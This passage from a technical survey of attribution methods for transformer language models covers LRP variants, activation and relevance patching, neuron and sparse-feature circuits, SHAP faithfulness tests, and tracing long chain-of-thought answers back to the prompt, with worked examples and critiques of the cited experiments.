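| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| Only 10 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

They conclude that most of the harm from the softmax rule comes from the middle and later layers. The SST correlations support this, since skipping the softmax in layers 7 to 12 works slightly better than skipping it everywhere, and layer 10 brings the largest gain of any single layer. On IMDB, however, skipping it in the first seven, eight or nine layers gave the highest correlation, 0.30. Skipping it only in the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20 but raised the deletion gap, so the two measures conflict on whether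 that change helped.

The experiment also changes two things at once, because in a layer that skips the softmax, the values receive all of the head's relevance instead of half. The improvement could come partly from restoring the balance between attention and the residual stream. Dropping the softmax rule but leaving the values with half would help separate the two effects.

You et al. list other limits. BERT was the only full transformer they tested, masked inputs may be unlike its training data, and they offer no tested fix, only a suggested rule that treats a larger part of the attention block as one unit. Another possible weakness is that they normalise each text's scores to add up to 1. If they do this by dividing by the plain total, a negative total would reverse the sign of every score and of the correlation.

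### Is leave-one-out the right standard?

A defender of AttnLRP can argue that attributions needn't agree with leave-one-out, which undervalues evidence that the text repeats. When evidence appears twice, a method that credits both copies would agree less with leave-one-out but explain the prediction better.

The deletion results partly support this reply. AttnLRP's gap was larger than leave-one-out's on SST and about twice as large on IMDB. Long reviews probably repeat their evidence more often, which would hurt leave-one-out most on IMDB. But part of the difference may come from the test, because You and colleagues drew the IMDB deletion curves by removing blocks of 16 tokens at a time, while the leave-one-out scores measured single tokens.

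The reply defends the softmax rule less well, because CP-LRP also beat leave-one-out on both datasets, and by more than AttnLRP did on IMDB. In the original evaluation, AttnLRP did much better than CP-LRP on film reviews, but the model was Llama 2 instead of BERT, so the best rule may depend on the model. The correlation with leave-one-out is still the more relevant result for someone who wants to know what would happen if a particular word were missing, and on SST it favours CP-LRP.

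### Relevance lost to positional encodings

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (NeurIPS, 2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier forms of LRP lose the relevance that belongs to this information. They treat each input as a pair, a token and its position, and assign relevance to both.

The rule is simplest when the model adds a position vector $P_i$ to the token's embedding $E_i$ before the first layer. Write $z_i = P_i + E_i$ for the sum. The epsilon rule then gives the position

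$$R_{P_i} = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R_{z_i}$$

for each entry of the vectors. If the position supplies 1 and the embedding supplies 3 in some entry with a relevance of 2, the position receives 0.5. A method that reports only the embedding's share loses that amount. In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, the positions' share of the total relevance was between 9% and 22%. The same rule covers position vectors that the model learned and those built from sine and cosine waves.

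Llama models use rotary encodings instead. At every layer, these rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so that the product of a query and a key depends on the distance between the two tokens. Bakish and colleagues apply AttnLRP's product rule to the rotation. Half of the relevance of each rotated query and key goes to the rotation matrix and half to the unrotated vector. In the example, A's key has a relevance of 0.240, so A's position would receive 0.120.

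The method, PA-LRP, collects these amounts separately at each layer. A token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of the embedding's relevance and the positive parts of the position's relevance from every layer. Because the negative parts are discarded, the final scores no longer add up to the output, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance. The scores also can't show which tokens count against the prediction.

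ALiBi, another positional encoding, adds a term to each attention logit that depends on the distance $i - j$ between two tokens. PA-LRP uses the rule for sums to divide the relevance of this distance between the two position numbers. For positions 101 and 100, whose distance is 1, a split that conserves relevance gives the first position 101 times the distance's relevance and the second −100 times. Numbering the tokens from a different starting point would change both shares but not the model's output.

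Bakish and colleagues also construct a case meant to show earlier rules failing completely, but their calculation leaves out the softmax. In a two-token model with ALiBi, they set the query and key maps to zero and both values to the same constant, so every earlier rule gives both tokens a score of zero. With a softmax, the attention weights would add up to 1 and the output would equal the constant regardless of the tokens' positions, so zero would be the correct score.

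Their experiments compare PA-LRP with AttnLRP by adding or removing tokens in order of relevance. On film reviews with Llama 2, PA-LRP reduced the error in the model's output by 14.5% in one of the two tests and by 3.4% in the other. For a smaller model, TinyLlama, the paper reports a 51% reduction, but in its table this figure belongs to a variant that uses only the positions' relevance. The full method reduced the error by 39% in the same test and did slightly worse than AttnLRP in the other.

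With Llama 3 and no fine-tuning, the error fell by about 8% on multiple-choice questions and 3% on next-word prediction. On DeiT, PA-LRP preserved the prediction better, by an average of 4 points, when the least relevant image patches were removed first. It did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons where the most relevant patches were removed first.

These gains are real but may not come from word order. The product rule gives a rotation matrix the same relevance as the query or key it rotates, so the position-only variant partly measures how relevant the queries and keys were at each layer. PA-LRP's results also depend heavily on how it collects positive contributions layer by layer. Without this step, its results on film reviews with Llama 2 were worse than AttnLRP's on three of four measures. A fairer baseline would be AttnLRP with the queries' and keys' relevance collected the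 same way.

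## Attributing predictions to attention heads, neurons and learned features

Relevance propagation scores every intermediate value in the network as it works back to the input tokens. Adding up the scores within one attention head gives that head's attribution score, and a single neuron's score needs no summing.

### Ranking and pruning translation heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used LRP in this way on models that translate from English. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, had six layers of eight heads each. For each word of the translation, they propagated the top logit back to the heads of one layer, added up the relevance within each head and divided by the layer's total. A head's final score was its average over many generated words. Because of the division, these scores can rank heads within a layer but not across layers.

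In every layer, a few heads ranked far above the rest. Many of them attended to an adjacent word or to a grammatically related one, such as a verb's subject. The top head in the first layer attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it usually gave its largest weight to the rarest word in the sentence, at least when that word was outside the 500 most common. Its largest weights were low on average, so ranking heads by how sharply they focus their attention would have placed it low.

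Voita and colleagues then multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. They measured translation quality with BLEU. On one dataset, where the full model scored about 30, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 points of that score. On subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model.

The gates determined which heads to remove, without using the relevance scores. Heads with recognisable roles were removed last, which supports the relevance ranking. But the encoder kept learning during pruning, and some surviving heads took over the roles of removed ones, so a removed head may have mattered in the original model.

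### Direct effects and patching

Direct logit attribution is a simpler way to score a component. It multiplies the vector $c_n$ that component $n$ adds to the residual stream at the last position by the output vector of the chosen token:

$$\text{DLA}_n = c_n \cdot U_w$$

ALTI-Logit starts with the same calculation. The scores leave out whatever a component does through later layers.

Suppose the head in the three-token example adds its output of 1.9 directly to a logit, and a later neuron adds twice the amount by which that output exceeds 1, which is 1.8. The logit is then 3.7, of which direct logit attribution assigns 1.9 to the head and 1.8 to the neuron. If the head's output were zero, the neuron would be inactive and the logit would be 0, so the head's full effect is 3.7.

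Activation patching measures the full effect. It runs the model on a second prompt $x'$, copies one component's activation $n(x')$ into the run on the original prompt $x$, and records the change in an output measure $\mathcal{L}$:

$$c(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Like leave-one-out scores, these effects don't have to add up to the output. In the example, replacing activations with zero gives effects of 3.7 for the head and 1.8 for the neuron, 5.5 in total. The main drawback is that the method needs one forward pass per component, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons.

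Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

In the example, the slope with respect to the head's output is 3, with 1 from the direct path and 2 through the neuron. The estimated fall from replacing 1.9 with zero is therefore 5.7. The actual fall is only 3.7, because the neuron switches off below 1 and the gradient at 1.9 doesn't account for that.

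### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \rho_n$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. The method, called relevance patching (RelP), takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

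RelP would also predict 5.7 in the example above, since LRP's rule for ReLU gives the same result as the gradient. Its advantage is clearer in normalisation. RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). If a patch replaces (3, 4) with (4, −3), the first output rises by 0.28. The gradient predicts a rise of 1.13, four times the actual rise. RelP predicts exactly 0.28 because it holds the divisor constant, and the divisor doesn't change when the two vectors have the same length. If a patch halves (3, 4), the output doesn't change. The gradient predicts this correctly, while RelP predicts a fall of 0.42. RelP therefore works best when the patch changes a vector's direction more than its length.

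Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on indirect-object identification, a standard task for studying language models. Given "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". The second prompt swaps the roles of the two names, and the output measure is the difference between their logits. For 100 pairs of prompts, they calculated the correlation of each estimate with activation patching. Four of their eight models show the range of results:

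| Model | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Feed-forward, AtP | Feed-forward, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The experiments used no special rule for attention, so the gains came from the rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates. The weak results on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, are a concern because exact patching takes the most compute on larger models.

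### Neurons and sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often prefer these features to neurons because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things.

Jafari and colleagues tested sets of components on matching a verb to its subject. They replaced everything outside a set with its average activation and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, about 100 sparse features preserved most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. RelP found sets about as good as those from integrated gradients, which needed 10 steps.

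*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons underrate neurons. Earlier work used the entries of a feed-forward block's output vector as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, before its second linear map, which made the sets about 100 times smaller. They suggest this works because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages the model to give each one a separate meaning.

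Replacing integrated gradients with a version of RelP that also holds attention weights constant closed most of the remaining gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's verb choices almost perfectly. Without them, the model did little better than it did with every neuron replaced by its average. The sentences followed simple templates, with 40 held-out pairs per template, so the result may not carry over to less regular text. In a second task, which required working out a city's state and then the state's capital, the study found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, and altering them changed the model's answer.

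RelP can also narrow a search before tests that take more compute. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used it to choose candidate neurons in Pythia-1B, then tested them by intervention. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients. However, the interventions could not have found a neuron that RelP had left out. The study's approach also gives too little credit to neurons that act through later feed-forward blocks, but the alternative can credit an earlier and a later neuron for the same effect, as patching did with the 5.5 in the example.

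### Sending the target backward

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) score components without a second prompt. They presented the same method at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Dual Path Attribution*.

The method extends direct logit attribution. Instead of comparing every component with the same output vector $U_w$, it changes that vector layer by layer to reflect what later layers do with a component's output. The result, called the effective target and written $\tau$ here, starts as $U_w$ at the last position and zero elsewhere. Each layer then updates it:

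$$\tau^{\text{mid}} = \tau^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{FF}}\big(\tau^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad \tau^{(l)} = \tau^{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{att}}\big(\tau^{\text{mid}}\big)$$

A component's score is its output vector multiplied by the effective target where the component writes to the residual stream. Without the two $g$ terms, the score would be direct logit attribution.

The first term, $g_{\text{FF}}$, covers the feed-forward block. In Llama and most other recent models, each feed-forward neuron multiplies two numbers computed from its input $x$. One is the content, $c = w_U \cdot x$. The other is the gate, $\alpha = g(s)$, where $s = w_G \cdot x$ and $g$ is a nonlinear function. The neuron then adds $\alpha c\, w_D$ to the residual stream. The target passes back through both:

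$$g_{\text{up}} = \alpha\,(w_D \cdot \tau)\, w_U, \qquad g_{\text{gate}} = \frac{\alpha}{s}\, c\,(w_D \cdot \tau)\, w_G$$

The content path holds the gate constant. The gate path holds the content and the ratio $\alpha/s$ constant, as LRP's identity rule does. Multiplying either vector by $x$ gives the neuron's full contribution, so adding the two vectors would count it twice. The method therefore weights them by $\mu_{\text{up}}$ and $\mu_{\text{gate}}$, which sum to 1 and are each ½ by default.

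An attention head has three paths. Write $\lambda_t$ for the effective target at position $t$ after it passes back through the head's output map. Leaving out normalisation and rotary encodings, the paths are

$$g_{V,s} = W_V \sum_t a_{ts}\,\lambda_t, \qquad g_{K,s} = W_K \sum_t \delta_{ts}\,\frac{q_t}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad g_{Q,t} = W_Q \sum_s \delta_{ts}\,\frac{k_s}{\sqrt{d}}$$

with

$$\delta_{ts} = a_{ts}\,(v_s - o_t)\cdot\lambda_t$$

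The factor $\delta_{ts}$ is the slope of the target with respect to an attention logit. The default weights are ½ for the value path and ¼ each for the query and key paths. In the three-token example, these weights give the same scores as AttnLRP. The default rules for gates also match AttnLRP's, so the adjustable weights are the main new element. Putting all the weight on the value path would give CP-LRP's treatment of attention.

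Jantsch and colleagues checked the method against exact activation patching on indirect-object identification. Over all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among heads with a real effect, the signs always matched and the rank correlation was 0.905. The rank correlation fell to 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise.

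In a second test, they ranked heads and neurons together and set components to zero. The score is the area under the curve when the model keeps only the top components, minus the area when it loses them, with the answer's probability measured relative to the original:

| Model | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Attribution patching | Heads ranked by activation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9 | 84.4 | 92.9 |
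| Llama 2 7B | 127.2 | 76.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.9 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 126.9 | 54.1 | 76.4 |

Scores can exceed 100 because keeping only the top components also removes those that work against the answer. On the name-copying task, Layer-wise Target Propagation beat attribution patching on all four models but lost to the simple ranking of heads on two. Ranking heads probably has an advantage on this task because copying a name depends heavily on attention. On recall of facts, Layer-wise Target Propagation did best on all four models. The comparison didn't include RelP or AttnLRP, the methods most similar to Layer-wise Target Propagation.

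The weights make a large difference. On indirect-object identification with Llama 3.1 8B, lowering the content path's weight in feed-forward blocks from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the score from 88 to 153. For scoring input tokens, the best settings were closer to equal weights. Conservation can't be used to choose between settings, because any weights that add up to 1 divide a neuron's contribution without counting it twice. Tuning the weights on a patching test requires the compute-intensive measurements that the method is meant to replace.

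Attributing only one token's logit also misses heads that help by lowering the logits of competing tokens. A contrastive target, the predicted token's logit minus a foil token's, would include heads that lower the foil's logit.

The method scores every component in one backward pass. On a set of long reading passages with Llama 3.1 8B, it took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds and used about as much memory.

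### Tracing one concept at a time

A high score for a neuron doesn't show what in the input activated it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by setting the relevance at a chosen layer to zero for all but a few neurons, then continuing the backward pass to the input with the usual LRP rules. The resulting map shows which parts of the input affected the prediction through those neurons. With fixed activations, the maps for all the neurons in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. The paper's experiments used image networks and time series, but the same masking could select one head or neuron in a transformer.

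To find out what a neuron represents, the method collects the examples in which the neuron was most relevant to a given class, rather than those that activated it most. In one image classifier, neurons that helped recognise safes responded to a watermark. One of them also helped recognise mops, whistles and can openers, whose training pictures had similar watermarks. But the classifier used the same neuron for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it could harm legitimate predictions.

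In a user study, people judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier. Those shown concept maps and example images recognised the border's influence 89% of the time when it was real and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time when it was not. Those shown integrated gradients scored 54% and 50%, about the same as guessing, but reported the highest confidence. The study doesn't show how much the concept maps and the example images each contributed.

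### Importance and direction

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions to sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. They trained probes to predict a film review's sentiment from the features at layer 7 and used SHAP to score each feature's part in the probe's prediction. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful". Importance is the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and of the effects, and direction is the same correlation with signs included:

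| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |

Only the values 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP had some ability to find features with large effects but couldn't predict which way they would push the output, while the linear probe's weights had some ability to predict the direction but couldn't find the features with large effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that importance and direction need separate tests.

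Part of SHAP's failure on direction probably comes from averaging. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the average SHAP score is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean over the reviews being explained and $\mu_j$ is its mean over 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference between the means is largely chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and means of 0.50 and 0.52 gets a score of −0.04, although raising it pushes the probe toward "positive".

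Scores for individual reviews matched the direction of a feature's effect better than average scores did. Among the features active in a review, the individual scores for the linear probe had a correlation of 0.14 with the signed effects of removing each feature, compared with −0.31 for the average scores. The individual scores were no better at measuring importance, and for the neural-network probe the average scores were clearly better, at 0.37 against 0.08.

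SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much more closely than with the measured effects. Their pairwise rank correlations were between 0.42 and 0.80 for the neural-network probe. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is faithful. However, all three explained the probe, while the interventions tested GPT-2, so some of the errors may come from probes that rely on features GPT-2 doesn't use for sentiment.

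In a last test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits that changed a sentence's sentiment in a known direction. When they added a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP often identified the features that changed, with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes across many features. Another likely reason is that features that respond to the deleted word are inactive in the edited sentence, so their SHAP values are close to zero.

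## Attributing long generated answers

Most methods so far explain one output at a time, usually the score of a single next token. A model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens, and each one depends on the prompt and the model's earlier tokens. If the last line of reasoning is "12 − 2 = 10", a method that explains the answer "10" will probably credit that line and miss the facts in the prompt that the numbers came from.

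Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this by applying AttnLRP to Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, on a task that required finding facts scattered through a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. They also ranked the prompt's tokens separately. The top 10% included 26% of the tokens that held the needed facts when the model answered directly, but less than 10% of them when it reasoned first. AttnLRP's attribution may well be correct for the last step, since the answer depends directly on the nearby text. But someone checking an answer usually wants to know which facts in the prompt led to it.

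### Chaining scores back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which keeps the scores between generated steps. It can use any base method that scores earlier text, such as leave-one-out or integrated gradients. To save computation, it usually works with sentences:

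1. Score each generated sentence against all the text before it, including earlier generated sentences.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each sentence's scores by their total, so that they add up to 1. These shares become the edge weights of a graph that runs from earlier sentences to later ones.
4. Multiply the weights along every path from a prompt sentence to the sentence being explained, and add up the paths.

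If the matrix $A$ holds the shares, with a row for each sentence and zeros in the prompt's rows, the fourth step is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because text can only influence what comes after it.

Suppose a prompt states that Ana has 3 boxes (P1), that each box holds 4 pens (P2) and that she gives away 2 pens (P3). The model writes "3 boxes of 4 pens is 12 pens" (G1), "12 − 2 = 10" (G2) and "The answer is 10" (G3). A base method might give these scores:

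| Sentence to explain | P1 | P2 | P3 | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | | |
| G2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | |
| G3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

After the second and third steps, G1 depends half on P1 and half on P2. G2 depends 0.4 on P3 and 0.6 on G1, so its shares for the three prompt sentences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. G3 depends 0.1 on P3, 0.1 on G1 and 0.8 on G2, which gives the prompt sentences 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, keeps only the direct scores for the prompt, so it would give P3 all the credit for the answer and P1 and P2 none.

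Because every row adds up to 1, the prompt's shares also add up to 1, however long the chain is. Chaining the raw scores instead would give 147, 147 and −16. P3 directly supports both G2 and G3, but it would look harmful because its score of −1 for G1 gets multiplied by 6 and then by 8. Walker and Ewetz show an example from their own data in which values also explode and signs reverse.

Normalisation also discards information. CAGE can't show that a fact counted against the answer, and a filler sentence with tiny scores passes on as much credit per unit of weight as a sentence with large scores. CAGE also assigns all the credit to the prompt, even when the model supplied a step from memory. If the model had written "a gross is 144", CAGE would still divide the responsibility for that sentence among the prompt's sentences.

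### Tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, using five base methods and three datasets. MorehopQA questions require combining facts from a passage. Each Facts prompt lists nine claims, and a prepared response repeats three of them. Math consists of word problems with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." inserted among the real ones.

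The main test replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentences, and tracked the probability of the original output. RISE is the area under the resulting probability curve. MAS also measures how well the sizes of the scores match the drops in probability. Lower is better for both. CAGE improved the results by 11% on average in the main table for MorehopQA and Facts, which covers the two 8-billion-parameter models, and by 16% in the table for Math, which covers all four models.

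CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in these two tables, but the margins varied widely. With leave-one-out as the base method, it lowered the area for Qwen3 8B on MorehopQA from 0.305 to 0.230. With attention multiplied by integrated gradients, the area for the same model on Facts fell only from 0.235 to 0.232. Normalisation also mattered mainly for leave-one-out. In a smaller test on MorehopQA, leave-one-out had an area of 0.186 with all the steps and 0.212 without the division by the total. For the attention-based scores, results were slightly better without the division.

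The average gain of 40% in the paper's abstract comes from a separate coverage test on Math. The test counts a real sentence as covered if its share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would get if the real sentences split the attribution equally. This is a poor test of whether a method finds the right sentences. In the paper's worked example, real and unrelated sentences alternate, so a method that gave every sentence the same score would get a perfect 1. CAGE's best average on the test was 0.635.

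### Why a fixed response limits the test

Deletion tests of this kind change the prompt but keep the original response. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which attributes reasoning about images, does the same so that newly generated reasoning can't affect the comparison. In the pen example, deleting P2 ("each box holds 4 pens") makes G1 less probable, but "The answer is 10" remains almost certain because G1 and G2 stay in the text. Tracking only the last sentence would therefore make P2 seem almost irrelevant, even though it has a clear effect on the probability of the whole response.

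Neither version shows what the model would have answered without P2. That would require the model to write new responses to the edited prompt. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish effects within one fixed response from effects on the responses a model might write, and note that measuring the second kind takes much more computation. An improvement on CAGE's tests is therefore good evidence that a method better identifies which sentences support the existing text, but only weak evidence that it better identifies which facts would change the answer.

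The graph also can't show that the model reasons the way its text describes. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes how reasoning tokens help the model produce its answer from what they mean to a person reading them as English. A strong edge from G1 to G2 means that the tokens of G1 made G2 more probable, but the model may have used those tokens differently from how a reader would.

Wei and colleagues built a full table of influence between steps for four reasoning models. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence or step at a time and rescores everything after it, so the number of forward passes grows only linearly with the number of steps. The prompt's relative influence was high at the start, fell as the reasoning developed, and usually rose again between the middle and about four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models had reached an answer and were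 checking it against the question, but they haven't yet tested this.

### Long reasoning at lower cost

Building a graph over tokens instead of sentences would require a separate attribution for every generated token. FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, avoids this by explaining a whole span at once. A token's value vector is the same for every position that attends to it, so the method adds up the attention weights first:

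$$\sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}$$

Here $S$ is the span to explain and $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output map. FlashTrace then scores each token with ALTI's closeness measure. It explains the answer first, then the reasoning tokens, weighting each by the score it received. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest older method in the comparison.

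By default, FlashTrace takes only one such step back through the reasoning. With the shares from the pen example, one step would give the prompt sentences 0.05, 0.05 and 0.42 and leave 0.48 on G1. A second step would recover the full result. Pan and colleagues found that one step was enough in their experiments, but a longer chain of dependent calculations may need more.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep negative scores and avoid separate steps. They add up the log-probabilities of all the response's tokens, then measure how far this total falls when end-of-text tokens replace all the prompt tokens being explained. One backward pass divides the fall among those tokens. Like DeepLIFT, it uses average slopes between the two runs. For an attention weight $a$ and a value $v$, the rule is

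$$\Delta(av) = \bar{a}\,\Delta v + \bar{v}\,\Delta a$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the runs and a bar denotes their average. Applied to the three-token attention head, with zero embeddings as the reference, DeltaTrace gives A, B and C scores of 2.15, 0.29 and −0.53. They add up to 1.9 and are almost the same as those from integrated gradients, which needs many more passes.

The total covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so an instruction that affects only the style of the reasoning could get a high score. On Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace had the smallest area under the deletion curve on 10 of 13 tasks. On a task with eight facts to retrieve, it found more of the marked evidence than FlashTrace (13.6% against 7.7%) but did worse on the deletion test.

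Long prompts can make attribution slow even when the output is short. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which uses second derivatives, took 1,230 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the inputs into overlapping windows cut this to 690 seconds but lowered the deletion score, where higher is better, from 0.58 to 0.54. Windows probably do more harm when the evidence is far from the text that depends on it.

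### Models reachable only through their outputs

Many commercial models return text but no probabilities or activations. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a small substitute for such a model in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. The substitute is an energy-based model. It gives each prompt and response pair a number called the energy, which should be low when the two belong together. It learns by contrasting the target model's real responses with text from people or other models and with mismatched pieces of prompts and responses.

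A second network, the interpreter, then learns to pick the prompt sentences behind a chosen response sentence $y_T$. Its training minimises

$$E(x_S, y_T) - E(x_{\setminus S}, y_T) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $x_S$ is the selected part of the prompt, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the rest, and $m$ holds the selection weights. The loss is low when the selected sentences fit the target, the others don't, and the selection is small. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational. The interpreter could select a sentence that matches the target even if the model never relied on it.

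Training the interpreter takes about 20,000 queries to the target model, and later explanations need no further queries. LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt in the same experiments, so the interpreter needs fewer queries overall after about 20 prompts.

To test a selection, Rezaee and colleagues have the target model write new text:

$$\text{sufficiency} = F\big(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T\big), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = F\big(\text{LLM}(x_{\setminus S}),\, y_T\big)$$

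The function $F$ measures how well the new text supports the original sentence. The main version uses a separate language model to check whether the new text implies or contradicts the original sentence. Comprehensiveness here is the support that remains after the selected sentences are removed, so lower is better, which is the opposite of the usual convention. The gap is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness.

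They ran this test on short biographies that the models wrote from lists of facts:

| Method | Sufficiency, Llama 3.1 8B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 3.1 8B | Gap, Llama 3.1 8B | Gap, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, using only output text | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Matching words between facts and response | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.180 |
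| Asking the model itself | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random selection | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The interpreter clearly beats random selection, but LIME does slightly better on both models, and Gemma's own explanations have the largest gap for Gemma. When $F$ instead measures similarity of meaning, by comparing vectors that represent whole sentences, word matching has a gap of 0.240 on Llama, compared with 0.023 for the interpreter. The interpreter's main advantage is that it needs little computation per explanation.

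### Text written from memory

After the interpreter's chosen facts were removed, Llama's new biographies still had an average support score of 0.512 for the original sentences. Rezaee and colleagues point out that models can write plausible text from memory. Llama's training data may have included these people, or the model may have inferred a missing fact from the remaining ones. A small drop in support therefore doesn't prove that the interpreter chose the wrong sentences.

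The scoring may also hide some of the effect. The judge model normally has a third option, "neutral", for text that neither implies nor contradicts a sentence, but $F$ leaves it out. If a new biography doesn't mention a birthplace, $F$ still divides its score between support and contradiction, so the result can be well above zero.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests the effect of memory by fine-tuning models on documents and comparing attributions before and after. For four removal-based methods on Llama 3 8B, the rankings before and after fine-tuning overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The paper treats this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. But if the fine-tuned model no longer needs the passage, a lower score correctly describes its behaviour. Whether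 to measure support or reliance depends on whether the goal is to check that a document backs up an answer or to find out why the model gave it. Reliance would be easier to test with biographies of invented people, because the model couldn't have learned their details in training.

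## How the methods compare on the same tasks

Whoever introduces an attribution method usually also chooses the models, competing methods and tests used to evaluate it. Running many methods on the same task is more informative. Several recent studies have done this, and they disagree about which method is best, partly for identifiable reasons.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb. A good attribution should give the verb's subject a high score. Each sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb. After "The dogs near the tree", for example, a model that relied on the nearest noun would write "barks" instead of "bark". The six models chose correctly 92% to 97% of the time, and the benchmark scores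 attributions only for the correct choices.

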